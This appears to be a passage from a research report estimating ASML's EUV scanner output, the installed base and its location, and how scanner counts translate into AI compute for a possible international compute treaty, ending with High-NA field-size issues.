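The April figures come from ASML (2026), an interview with its two senior executives. A similar interview in July, ASML (2026), gives 65 machines for 2026 and growth of 30 per cent in 2027. Dassen used the totals of 85 and 110 in his call with analysts the same day, and called 85 a fair balance between what customers were asking for and what ASML had asked of its suppliers. Three months later, ASML no longer expected its planned supply to satisfy customers in 2027 or 2028 and wanted to go beyond the increase it was studying for 2028, according to *ASML expects demand to outstrip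 supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) from the electronics news site Evertiq.

The 2027 figure deserves more trust than the target of 2022 did, because by July 2026 customers had ordered almost all the EUV scanners ASML planned to build in 2027, whereas the earlier target was a plan for capacity that was not backed by orders. The 2028 figure is less certain. ASML had received many orders for that year but far fewer than 110, and Dassen said that the company was preparing based on what customers had told it. If investment in AI fell sharply, some of those customers would presumably order fewer scanners than they had indicated. Some have already asked about orders for 2029 and even 2030, but asking does not commit them to buy. ASML will next revise its long-term outlook on 10 June 2027, and negotiators would do well to leave their baseline figures open until then.

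Forecasts for High-NA scanners are even vaguer. ASML recognised revenue from two in the last quarter of 2025, half of that year's total. Fouquet says the company will match High-NA output to demand as customers decide when to use the machines in mass production, and has kept some flexibility in its plans to do so. ASML's earlier plan for 20 machines a year in 2027 or 2028 was a target for production capacity, so it doesn't indicate how many the company will sell.

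### What sets the pace of expansion

Zeiss's mirrors, which need repeated polishing and measurement, are probably the tightest limit on production. To supply optics for 110 scanners a year, Zeiss needs more polishing and measuring equipment than it needed for 44, and people who know how to use it. The supply of optics also determines which models ASML can build. ASML's older 3600D uses Zeiss optics specific to that model, and Dassen expected the last of these to run out in 2026. After that, ASML would build only newer models, even if a customer still wanted a 3600D.

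ASML's own cleanrooms will limit output later. Fouquet told analysts that the 30 per cent increases in 2027 and 2028 both fit into existing buildings if the company uses them more efficiently. He gave no upper bound, but ASML will presumably need new buildings at some point above 110 machines a year. High-NA scanners and DUV machines use the same resources, and ASML is also trying to raise its output of immersion DUV scanners by 30 per cent in 2027. It could favour EUV for a while, though its customers need both EUV and DUV machines to make a chip.

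Staffing limits how many scanners ASML can build and install. ASML builds and tests each scanner, takes it apart for transport, and sends a team to reassemble it in the customer's fab, where it takes months to bring into production. Fouquet cited the strength of these installation teams as one reason ASML could respond to 2026 demand. Fab construction can also be a limit, because an extra scanner adds nothing to the supply of chips until the building that will house it is finished.

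Long lead times slow the response to new demand, but they would help a treaty body. Customers order machines a year or two before delivery, so ASML knows well in advance who will receive nearly every scanner it builds. If it had to share its order book, inspectors would learn of a planned build-up before the machines existed. Existing orders would also make a sudden cap harder to impose. ASML had €38.8 billion of unfilled orders for all its products at the end of 2025, and customers who had built fabs around promised machines would expect compensation.

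If customers paid whatever it cost, ASML could probably keep increasing output by about 30 per cent a year until 2028, and then by 15 to 20 per cent a year while it and Zeiss built new plants. It would then make 145 to 160 Low-NA scanners in 2030. Output rose faster between 2025 and 2026, by nearly 50 per cent from 44 to about 65, but ASML was then using spare capacity that it no longer has. Extra money could do little before 2028, because suppliers must already be working on many of the parts for 2027. It would help more from 2028 onwards if customers financed new plants early, as Intel, Samsung and TSMC financed ASML in 2012. Governments could do the same, and a state that expected a cap in 2030 would have a reason to start paying now.

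### The machines already in fabs

ASML recognised sales of 296 Low-NA scanners from 2018 to 2025. With the 65 or so that it expects to ship in 2026, customers will have about 360 at the end of the year, plus perhaps ten High-NA machines. This count excludes two or three dozen scanners sold before 2018, some of them very slow. It also mixes recognised sales up to 2025 with shipments in 2026, which could make the total wrong by about a dozen. No official figure exists to check it against, but the number of working EUV scanners is very likely between 340 and 400.

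Where the scanners are is less certain, because ASML publishes no list of owners. TSMC has said it has a little over half of them, and nearly all of its scanners are in Taiwan, with some in Arizona. Samsung and SK Hynix have most of the others, in South Korea. Intel uses EUV in the United States and Ireland, the American memory maker Micron uses it in Taiwan and Japan, and the Japanese start-up Rapidus has a small number of scanners. Based on this, roughly 180 to 220 of the 360 are in Taiwan, 80 to 120 in South Korea, 30 to 50 in the United States, and 15 to 30 in Ireland, Japan and a few research centres. China has none from ASML. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government had licensed the sale of one scanner to a Chinese customer in 2018 but, after pressure from the United States, did not renew the licence when it expired in 2019.

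This division is changing. Memory makers accounted for about a third of ASML's system sales in 2025, but for 49 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and ASML expects its sales to them to grow by 75 per cent over the year. Although these figures include DUV machines and so are only a rough guide to EUV sales, South Korea's share of EUV scanners is probably rising, and the share available for printing AI processors is probably falling. If a treaty gave each state a quota in proportion to its holdings, South Korea would have reason to prefer a later base year than Taiwan would.

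Nobody yet knows how long an EUV scanner lasts. The first production machine left the factory in 2013, and most of the machines in use are less than six years old. The best guide is ASML's older products. More than nine in ten of the lithography systems it has sold over the past three decades are still working. The molten tin and powerful laser inside an EUV scanner cause more wear, but owners can replace worn parts. A working life of 15 to 25 years seems reasonable, provided ASML continues to service the machines.

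Owners also have little reason to scrap EUV scanners at present. When a chipmaker moves its most advanced products to new scanners, the old ones can keep making the previous generation of chips. In 2026 ASML's customers were adding capacity for 5, 4 and 3 nm chips because AI companies wanted more of those too. A scanner no longer needed in one fab can also move to another. ASML takes back and refurbishes some kinds of lithography machine, and it sold 27 used systems in 2025 and eight in the third quarter of 2026. Most were probably DUV, since few EUV scanners are old enough to resell. A second-hand market is likely to develop as EUV machines age, and a treaty that counted only new deliveries would miss those transfers.

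Field upgrades pose a different problem for a count because they add output without adding machines. ASML sells packages that make existing scanners faster, and Dassen says many of these now consist largely of software and take up little machine time. An inspector who watched every crate entering a fab could miss such an upgrade. New machines are also faster than earlier ones, so the 30 per cent increase in scanners planned for 2027 would add about 45 per cent more wafer capacity.

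Even without upgrades, a scanner needs constant maintenance. Tin dirties the collector mirror, the droplet generator wears out, and the laser and moving stages need adjustment. ASML's engineers do much of this work at the customer's site with parts the company supplies. ASML reuses 90 per cent of the parts that come back from fabs and its own factories. Service and upgrades for all its machines brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. ASML expects this revenue to grow by more than 30 per cent in 2026, partly because more EUV scanners are in use.

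We can only guess how long a fab could keep its scanners running without ASML. Output would probably start to fall within months. A large owner could hold out longer by stripping some machines for parts, and its own technicians would learn as they went. A fab with 50 scanners might still have 20 or 30 running after a year, while a fab with two could easily have none. An inspector who found a scanner would therefore have to check whether it still printed wafers.

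### How the stock could grow in ten years

The number of scanners in 2036 depends mostly on how many ASML builds from now on. The three paths below start from 360 Low-NA machines at the end of 2026 and exclude High-NA machines. On the low path, demand slumps and ASML sells 50 a year, slightly more than its average for 2023 to 2025. On the middle path, it builds 85 in 2027 and 110 in every later year. On the high path, it builds 110 in 2028 and then raises annual output by up to 20 machines each year until it reaches 200.

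| Path | Built 2027–2036 | In use, end of 2031 | End of 2036, none retired | End of 2036, 15-year life | End of 2036, 10-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 610 | 860 | 740 | 500 |
| Middle | 1,075 | 885 | 1,435 | 1,320 | 1,075 |
| High | 1,635 | 1,005 | 1,995 | 1,880 | 1,635 |

On the middle path, the stock quadruples in ten years if owners retire no machines, an average increase of 15 per cent a year. The number of scanners rises by 24 per cent in 2027 and 25 per cent in 2028, and the growth rate does not fall below 10 per cent until 2034. By the end of 2028 there would be 555 machines, about one and a half times as many as two years earlier. AI models change faster than this, but the growth is still fast for a measure that is supposed to stay stable between reviews. A treaty that took effect in 2027 would face the fastest growth in its first two years, before its inspectors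 had much experience.

Uncertainty about output matters less over five years than over ten. At the end of 2031 the high path has only 14 per cent more scanners than the middle one, because ASML cannot expand quickly. A slump would leave the stock 31 per cent below the middle path. By 2036 the high path has more than twice as many scanners as the low one. Parties could reasonably fix a number for five years, but a number for ten would be mostly a guess about demand for AI chips.

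How long scanners last has little effect on the number in use until the 2030s. With a 15-year life, scanners sold in 2018 would start to retire in 2033, and only 117 machines would be retired by the end of 2036. With a ten-year life, every scanner now in use would be retired by then, but that seems improbable while ASML maintains them. Even if ASML stopped building Low-NA scanners at the end of 2026, about 360 would still be in use in 2032 and, with a 15-year life, about 245 at the end of 2036.

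## Converting scanners into AI compute, and how the ratio changes

Drafters of a treaty that counts scanners need to know how much AI compute each scanner can supply. The annual amount equals the number of exposures a scanner makes in a year, divided by the number of EUV exposures each wafer needs, then multiplied by the number of good chips per wafer and the computing power of each chip. Industry figures suggest that about three and a half scanners, working for a year, print the chips for one gigawatt of AI data centres. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from two to six, and it changes every year.

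### From exposures to gigawatts

A scanner's yearly output is

exposures per year = wafers per hour × 8,760 hours × uptime

where uptime is the share of the year in which the machine is available to print. AI companies usually measure their data centres by electrical power, in gigawatts (GW), so most estimates use that unit too.

Dylan Patel runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he estimates that one gigawatt of systems built on Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI chips, takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 wafers of 5 nm logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 lithography steps, 20 of them on an EUV scanner, so the 3 nm wafers alone need 1.1 million EUV exposures.

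Patel puts the total at roughly two million but doesn't give the exposures for the other wafers, which can be estimated. If a 5 nm wafer takes 14 EUV exposures, the 5 nm wafers need 84,000. That leaves just over 800,000 for memory, or nearly five exposures per DRAM wafer. Five is plausible for the newest DRAM, but the number varies by manufacturer and is rising. ASML (2025) told investors that its DRAM customers were adding EUV layers in their latest and future generations.

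Patel assumes that a scanner exposes 75 wafers an hour with 90 per cent uptime, which gives 591,000 exposures a year. Dividing the two million exposures by 591,000 gives 3.4 scanners, which he rounds to 3.5. At his prices, those scanners cost about $1.2 billion and the data centre about $50 billion. The same machines could print the chips for another gigawatt the next year.

### Why scanners run so far below their advertised speed

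ASML rates its newest standard scanner at 220 wafers an hour or more, about three times the speed Patel assumes. If the machine ran at 220 wafers an hour with 90 per cent uptime, it would make 1.7 million exposures a year, and a gigawatt of AI compute would require little more than one scanner.

Real scanners are much slower than that. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a set of ASML conference slides, plots the total number of wafers exposed on the company's production EUV machines. The total rose from 59 million at the end of 2021 to 111 million a year later, while the number of machines shipped rose from 127 to 181. That is about 340,000 exposures per machine in 2022, or 38 for every hour of the year. Some of those machines took months to install. If the 127 shipped by the end of 2021 made all the exposures, each made about 410,000.

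The same slides show how widely performance varied. The best single machine exposed more than 3,000 wafers in one day and averaged over 2,900 a day for a week, which would come to more than a million a year. Only 51 machines passed half a million in 2022, up from 15 in 2021. In the first quarter of 2023, the whole installed base made only 13 million exposures, or about 280,000 per machine at an annual rate. Demand for chips was weak at the time, and even fast scanners make fewer exposures when there are fewer wafers to print.

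Part of the gap comes from ASML's test conditions. ASML measures speed on a wafer with 96 full fields, using a clean collector mirror and a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). The dose is the light energy the resist receives. Fabs often use a higher dose to reduce random defects, which means the scanner has to expose each field for longer.

The effect of dose on throughput is easy to estimate from an older model. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C*, that scanner prints 170 wafers an hour at 20 mJ/cm² and 135 at 30 mJ/cm², or one wafer every 21 and 27 seconds respectively. Each extra 10 mJ/cm² adds about 5.5 seconds per wafer, which leaves about ten seconds for loading, aligning and moving the wafer at any dose. At 60 mJ/cm², the scanner would print about 83 wafers an hour.

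The pellicle over the mask slows the scanner further, because EUV light has to cross it twice. In an early ASML test that CDRinfo reported, a pellicle that let 83 per cent of the light through cut a scanner's speed from 125 wafers an hour to 100. Newer pellicles transmit more than 90 per cent. Scanners also lose time to tin on the collector mirror, mask changes, test wafers and waits for other machines in the fab.

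Patel's 75 wafers an hour at 90 per cent uptime averages about 67 an hour over the year, or 31 per cent of the newest machine's rating. The machines of 2022 were rated at perhaps 135 wafers an hour on average and achieved 28 per cent of that. So his figure is reasonable for a new scanner in a busy fab but probably too high for the installed base, which still includes many slower machines.

TSMC's output provides a second check. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its dataset on chip components divides TSMC's revenue by estimated wafer prices to estimate how many wafers the company sold. For 2025 it finds about 1.28 million at 3 nm and 2.17 million at 5 nm. With 20 exposures per 3 nm wafer and 14 per 5 nm wafer, those wafers needed 56 million exposures. TSMC owned roughly 150 scanners at the end of that year, so each averaged about 370,000 exposures. The real figure must be somewhat higher, because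 TSMC also used its scanners for 2 nm chips, some older products and development. Around 400,000 exposures per scanner per year seems a fair estimate for the installed base.

### Checking the number of wafers

If real scanners make 400,000 exposures a year, Patel's two million exposures would take five scanners instead of three and a half. But two million may also be too high. Patel's appears to be the only published estimate that covers every step from scanners to gigawatts, so the best available check is to recalculate its largest term, the 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic.

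Epoch AI's formula for the wafers that a given number of chips consumes is

wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

A die is one piece of silicon cut from the wafer, and yield is the share of dies that work. A Rubin processor contains two large compute dies, each close to 26 by 33 millimetres, the largest field a scanner can print. About 60 such dies fit on a wafer. Epoch AI gives die yields of 50 to 85 per cent for advanced processes, with larger dies at the lower end. A packaging yield of 95 per cent is a reasonable assumption.

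If each processor, together with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws three kilowatts, one gigawatt supports about 333,000 processors with 667,000 compute dies. Between 28 and 48 good dies per wafer survive packaging, so these processors require 14,000 to 23,000 wafers. Patel's figure is two to four times as high, partly because he counts every 3 nm chip in the system, including the central processors, network switches and network adapters that Nvidia makes at 3 nm for this generation. Those chips could plausibly double the total, but they seem unlikely to quadruple it.

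Actual production in 2025 also points to a lower number. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers of AI chips used about 10 per cent of the world's 3 and 5 nm wafers that year, or about 380,000 wafers. The power of the chips made from them is less certain. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, all the AI chips it tracked would draw over 10 GW, before any overhead for servers and buildings. Multiplying the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025 by the 1,000 watts that a current chip draws gives a higher estimate of 20 GW. At recent growth rates, chips sold in 2025 would account for nearly three-fifths of the total power. Adding 50 per cent for servers, networks and cooling brings the 2025 chips to between 9 and 17 GW of data centres, or 22,000 to 44,000 logic wafers per gigawatt.

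That range covers accelerators only, and mostly an older generation that drew less power per wafer. Even so, about 30,000 wafers of 3 nm logic per gigawatt looks at least as likely as 55,000. This would cut the total to 1.5 million exposures. If each scanner makes 400,000 exposures a year, the work would take 3.8 scanners. This is close to Patel's answer because his two probable errors roughly cancel.

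The next table starts from Patel's figures and changes one assumption at a time. The last two rows combine several changes.

| Assumption | Exposures per GW | Exposures per scanner per year | Scanners per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 2.0 million | 591,000 | 3.4 |
| Scanners as slow as the 2022 average | 2.0 million | 340,000 | 5.9 |
| New scanners at half their rated speed | 2.0 million | 867,000 | 2.3 |
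| 30,000 wafers of 3 nm logic | 1.5 million | 591,000 | 2.5 |
| 25 EUV exposures per 3 nm wafer | 2.3 million | 591,000 | 3.8 |
| Two EUV exposures per DRAM wafer | 1.5 million | 591,000 | 2.6 |
| Eight EUV exposures per DRAM wafer | 2.5 million | 591,000 | 4.3 |
| Fast scanners, 30,000 logic wafers, two DRAM exposures | 1.0 million | 867,000 | 1.2 |
| Slow scanners, 25 logic exposures, eight DRAM exposures | 2.8 million | 340,000 | 8.3 |

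Scanner speed is the assumption that matters most and the one inspectors could most easily replace with data, because every scanner logs its exposures. With logs from a few fabs, the parties could probably narrow the range from a factor of seven to a factor of two. The number of wafers per gigawatt would stay uncertain for longer, because chip designers keep their yields secret.

The last step is to convert gigawatts into computing power, commonly measured in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the H100's. Patel puts Rubin at about 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly five times as many as an H100. If the ratio is similar at 8 bits, one gigawatt of Rubin chips provides about 1.7 million H100-equivalents,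 and one scanner supplies nearly half a million a year.

The same scanner would supply less computing power if it were used to make older chips. An Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a capacity of 1.1 GW, according to Epoch AI. A gigawatt of Rubin would therefore do more than two and a half times as much computing as a gigawatt at New Carlisle. A treaty with limits in gigawatts would need fewer revisions than one with limits in H100-equivalents, but only because gigawatts don't measure this improvement in computing per watt.

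### A fixed number of scanners still adds compute

The conversion estimates how many new chips a given stock of scanners can produce each year. If the parties froze the installed base at the 360 scanners expected at the end of 2026, and a quarter of them were used to make AI chips, fabs would still produce enough chips for about 26 GW of new data centres every year. A cap on scanners therefore limits how fast the world's compute grows, but the total keeps growing until owners retire old chips as fast as fabs make new ones.

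Owners would probably retire chips late under a cap. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, but developers keep using such chips for other work. When new chips are scarce, old ones become more valuable. Patel reports that AI companies have signed contracts to rent roughly two-year-old H100s for two or three more years at up to $2.40 an hour, while the chips cost their owners about $1.40 an hour to run and pay off.

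### Why compute grows faster than the number of scanners

On the middle path for ASML's output, the installed base grows 2.5-fold in the five years to the end of 2031, from 360 scanners to 885, or about 20 per cent a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Five years at that rate would multiply the computing power sold each quarter by 98, a factor about 39 times that of the installed base.

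The 98-fold increase is not a forecast. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has been much slower since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but says they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July 2026. Epoch AI's higher figure of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 measures the total stock of AI compute. Sales are the right measure to compare with scanners, because scanners produce a flow of new chips.

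The growth in sales is the product of four factors:

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners in use | 1.20 | 2.5 |
| Exposures per scanner | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| Share of EUV capacity that makes AI chips | 1.40 | 5.4 |
| AI compute per exposure | 1.38 | 5.0 |
| All four multiplied | 2.5 | 98 |

Only the first factor comes from the count of machines. The second is an estimate of how quickly scanners will get faster. The third uses Epoch AI's finding that AI chips used 7.1 per cent of advanced logic capacity in 2024 and about 10 per cent in 2025. The fourth is 2.5 divided by the product of the other three, and it covers better chip designs, better yields and smaller transistors.

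The split between the last two factors is approximate. Other Epoch AI pages put the AI share at about 11 per cent in both years and at 12 per cent in 2025. If the share did not rise, compute per exposure must have grown 1.9-fold a year. But the split in the table fits Epoch AI's figure of about 1.6-fold annual growth in the performance of a single AI chip since 2015. Newer chips contain more silicon (Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for example, went from one large die to two), so compute per exposure should grow more slowly than compute per chip.

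### Faster scanners

Scanner speed depends heavily on the power of the light source. ASML's first prototype source delivered one watt in 2010, and by 2018 the company had reached 250 watts, enough for volume production. In April 2025 it demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. Most of the gain came from firing 100,000 tin droplets a second, up from 60,000 in its current products.

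Michael Purvis, ASML's lead technologist for its EUV light source, says the source can sustain 1,000 watts under the conditions customers need, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026). ASML says it will be some time before it can sell such a source. An ASML executive expects a scanner to process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030, up from 220 now. Scanners could eventually reach 400 to 500, according to van Gerven's *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (2026).

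To reach those speeds, ASML must make the stages and wafer handlers much faster as well as increase the light. At 330 wafers an hour, the scanner has about 11 seconds for each wafer, but the older model in the dose calculation spent about ten seconds per wafer on handling and movement alone. Each generation since 2018 has had faster stages and a stronger source.

New scanners raise average throughput only slowly, because the old ones stay in use. The about 360 machines in fabs at the end of 2026 have an average rating of perhaps 170 wafers an hour. If the 525 built over the following five years average 280, the installed base would average about 235 at the end of 2031, an increase of nearly 7 per cent a year. Upgrades to existing machines could raise this to the 8 per cent in the table. If every machine in use somehow reached 330, the increase would be 14 per cent a year, and exposures per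 scanner would almost double in five years.

Chipmakers can also use extra light to make better chips rather than more of them, by raising the dose to reduce defects or by printing more layers with EUV. High-NA scanners complicate the count further, because one High-NA exposure can replace several Low-NA ones. SemiAnalysis describes an Intel test in which one replaced three.

Patel expects about 700 scanners by 2030, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. He says he leaves faster scanners out of this projection for simplicity. His count also looks low, because ASML has raised its plans since March 2026 and the middle path reaches 775. With 775 scanners and faster models included, the theoretical maximum would be closer to 300 GW a year.

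### Taking capacity from phones and computers

The largest factor in the table is the growing share of EUV capacity used to make AI chips, and this growth cannot continue for long. AI chips accounted for about a tenth of advanced logic in 2025, so their share can rise at most tenfold. If it grew 1.4-fold a year, it would pass one half in 2030 and reach 100 per cent in 2032.

In practice the limit will come earlier. Phones, computers, cars and network equipment all need advanced chips, and AI data centres need ordinary processors as well as accelerators. TSMC also prefers not to depend too much on AI. Patel says TSMC would rather give capacity to Amazon's general-purpose processors than to Amazon's AI chips, because it expects steadier growth from the processors. A maximum AI share of 60 to 80 per cent seems more realistic.

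Patel thinks the shift is already over and that phone and PC makers have no more capacity to give up. This is hard to reconcile with logic production in 2025, when Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers combined, according to Epoch AI. His view is more convincing for 2026 and 2027. When Google asked TSMC for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC offered only 5 to 10 per cent more for 2026. Apple is moving its phone chips to 2 nm, and Patel's interviewer, citing figures from SemiAnalysis, says that Nvidia will have around 70 per cent or more of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2027. If this is right, the AI share is rising much faster than 1.4-fold a year and will reach its limit before 2030.

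The conversion ratio provides another estimate of the current AI share. Patel expects about 20 GW of new data-centre capacity in the United States in 2026. At three and a half scanners per gigawatt, printing the chips for that capacity takes 70 scanners, or about a fifth of the average number in use that year. Either the AI share has roughly doubled since 2025, or the ratio overstates the number of scanners needed, or both.

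Until AI's share of scanners reaches its limit, a cap on scanners would do little to restrict AI. Suppose there are 100 scanners and AI uses ten. If a treaty removed ten scanners, AI companies could outbid other customers and keep all ten of theirs, while everyone else would share 80 instead of 90. Now suppose AI uses 80 of the 100. If AI again lost none, the same cut would leave everyone else with ten scanners instead of 20. Governments and phone makers would resist that much more strongly, so AI would probably have to absorb part of the cut.

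Once the share of fab capacity given to AI chips stops rising, growth in AI chip sales falls from 2.5-fold to about 1.8-fold a year (1.20 × 1.08 × 1.38). Over five years, sales would grow 18-fold instead of 98-fold. Scanner supply would then account for much more of the total, and each scanner a treaty allowed or refused would have a predictable effect on AI. A treaty that took effect in 2027 might therefore begin to restrict AI only around 2029 or 2030, unless it also limited the share of capacity that fabs may give to AI chips.

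A cap on scanners would limit a single AI developer less tightly than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as chip sales, because the largest developers have devoted more and more chips to a single training run. They could keep doing this for a while under a cap by buying a larger share of the chips or using more of their own chips for training.

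### Memory and packaging

Other parts of the supply chain may limit AI compute before scanners do. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. Packaging then became easier to get, but high-bandwidth memory grew scarcer, and by the last quarter of 2025 the four took 97 per cent of the world's supply. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. During such a shortage, the conversion ratio gives only an upper limit on the compute that an extra scanner in a logic fab could add. An extra scanner in a memory fab might add a lot, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's EUV machines. Patel expects scanners themselves to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029, about when the AI share of logic would also stop rising.

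### Better chips from the same exposures

Chip designers can raise the compute from each exposure without changing the scanner. Smaller transistors help, but they usually need more EUV layers, and the extra exposures offset part of the gain. Better architecture and lower numerical precision also raise compute, and they do not require extra exposures.

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. Halving it roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can perform. AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 8, and for some purposes to 4, because they found that their models still work well with less precise numbers. Epoch AI considers most of the easy gains used up. Models get worse well before precision reaches its minimum of one bit, so growth in compute per exposure may slow after the industry finishes moving to 4 bits.

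The H100-equivalent compares chips on 8-bit operations, so it doesn't capture the move to lower-precision arithmetic. Patel says that Nvidia designed Rubin mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit arithmetic. A developer that switches a model from 8 bits to 4 could get up to twice as much work from the same chips, while a treaty's accounts in H100-equivalents would show no change.

Counts of operations also leave out how quickly chips exchange data, and chips that wait for data waste much of their computing power. Large models run on many chips at once; the Chinese developer DeepSeek spread one across 160. According to Patel, data moves within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second, between chips in the same rack at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that.

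Nvidia's Hopper chips and its newer Blackwell chips are made with the same family of TSMC processes, so their wafers need about the same number of EUV exposures. Blackwell performs two or three times as many operations per chip, but Patel puts the difference at about 20-fold when the two run DeepSeek's model or Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second. Much of that difference comes from faster connections between chips. Patel picked a speed that suits Blackwell, and the gap would be smaller at slower speeds. Even so, the same scanners produced far more useful computing with Blackwell than with Hopper.

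Epoch AI has begun to measure this effect across the industry. Its *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure takes account of memory and communication between chips. A treaty concerned with how many AI agents a state can run would therefore need to raise its conversion ratio nearly twice as fast each year as a treaty concerned with raw arithmetic.

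### Better algorithms from the same compute

Software improvements do not change the conversion ratio, but they weaken the limit on capability that the ratio is meant to support. Patel says OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is far better than its GPT-4 from 2023, yet uses fewer parameters per token and costs much less to run. The same H100 can therefore produce more and better output now than when it was new.

Prices give a rough idea of the pace. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Algorithms account for only part of this. AI chips deliver about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, which leaves roughly a sevenfold annual fall at the low end of the range. The remaining causes include smaller models, better software for running them and lower profit margins, which prices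 alone can't separate.

Training efficiency matters more for a treaty meant to stop a state from building a dangerous model, but there is little recent evidence on it. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024), which found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to 14 months. The data ended in 2023, before developers began to rely on training models to reason at length, and progress may have sped up or slowed down since.

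At the central estimate, developers would need 180 times less compute after five years to reach the same level. The reduction would be about 20-fold with a halving time of 14 months, and about 4,000-fold with five months. A strict cap on chips would probably also slow this progress, because some improvements work only at large scale and researchers need compute to discover new ones. But if the central rate continued, a training run that takes 100,000 accelerators in 2026 would take about 550 of the same chips in 2031. A state could assemble that many from its existing data centres without making new chips.

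## Adjusting the count for High-NA scanners

The count of 360 scanners leaves out High-NA machines, each of which can print in one exposure some patterns that take a Low-NA machine two or three. The omission hardly matters yet because so few High-NA machines exist. But chipmakers plan to use many more from 2028, so the parties to a ten-year treaty would have to decide how many Low-NA machines each one counts as. For AI logic chips, the number is probably between 0.8 and 2.4, depending mainly on how many layers of the chip need High-NA's finer resolution.

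### What changes at a numerical aperture of 0.55

High-NA scanners use the same 13.5 nm light as Low-NA ones but gather it over a wider range of angles, which takes larger mirrors. With k1 at 0.32 for both, the Rayleigh formula gives

Low-NA: 0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 13.1 nm

High-NA: 0.32 × 13.5 / 0.55 = 7.9 nm

Features can therefore be about 1.7 times smaller in each direction. ASML's product page for the current model, *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B*, equates this to 2.9 times as many transistors in the same area. *High NA EUV lithography*, from the Belgian research centre imec, confirms the resolution in practice and reports that imec printed lines at a pitch of 16 nm in one exposure in 2024. Pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so each line was 8 nm wide. A Low-NA scanner reaches about 26 nm. High-NA mainly saves exposures on layers with a pitch between those two values, and most layers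 of a chip are coarser.

A High-NA scanner prints a sharper image but has a shallower depth of focus. Depth of focus is proportional to wavelength / NA², so a High-NA scanner has 36 per cent of the depth of a Low-NA one. Fabs therefore have to keep the wafer flatter and use thinner resist. Thinner resist absorbs less light, which may be one reason ASML rates its High-NA scanners at a dose of 50 mJ/cm² and its current Low-NA model at 30 mJ/cm².

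The mask was a harder problem for the designers. An EUV mask is a mirror, so light has to strike it at an angle, about 6° from the perpendicular, for the reflected beam to miss the incoming one. Low-NA optics shrink the mask's image fourfold, and at the mask their light spreads about 5° to either side of its central ray, so the two beams just clear each other. At an NA of 0.55, the same fourfold reduction would make the spread 8°, and the beams would overlap. A larger angle would separate them, but the raised pattern on the mask would then cast longer shadows.

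ASML and Zeiss instead used anamorphic optics, which shrink the image eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other. This reduces the spread in the critical direction to 4°. It also halves the area that one exposure can cover, because the mask is no larger than before. *Design of an all-facet illuminator for high NA EUV lithography exposure tool* (2025) presents a numerical aperture of 0.55 as the best compromise, because earlier designs at 0.50 covered only a quarter of the usual field and at 0.60 too little light got through.

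### Why the half-size field matters for AI chips

A Low-NA scanner exposes a field of up to 26 by 33 mm, while a High-NA scanner's field is at most 26 by 16.5 mm. Phone and PC processors and DRAM chips fit easily in the High-NA field. The compute dies in Nvidia's Rubin nearly fill the Low-NA field, so they are too big for the High-NA one. Even a 20 by 20 mm die, with less than half the area of Rubin's, doesn't fit, because the High-NA field is only 16.5 mm on its short side.

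According to Intel, chip designers have two ways around the half-field limit. They can divide the chip into pieces that each fit in a half field, or they can stitch two half fields together. For a stitched layer, the scanner prints each half of the die from a separate mask, and the lines must meet at the seam to within about a nanometre. Only the layers that use High-NA need a seam. Dividing the die avoids the seam but puts more connections between separate pieces of silicon, where data moves more slowly and uses more power. Nvidia already joins two large dies in each processor and would have to join four if it divided them.

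Stitching probably also slows the scanner. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) gives the EXE:5200B a speed of 135 wafers an hour in what ASML calls AB mode, compared with its usual rating of 175. "AB" most likely means that neighbouring fields get different masks, A and B, as a stitched die requires. AB mode adds about six seconds per wafer, a plausible time for swapping masks.

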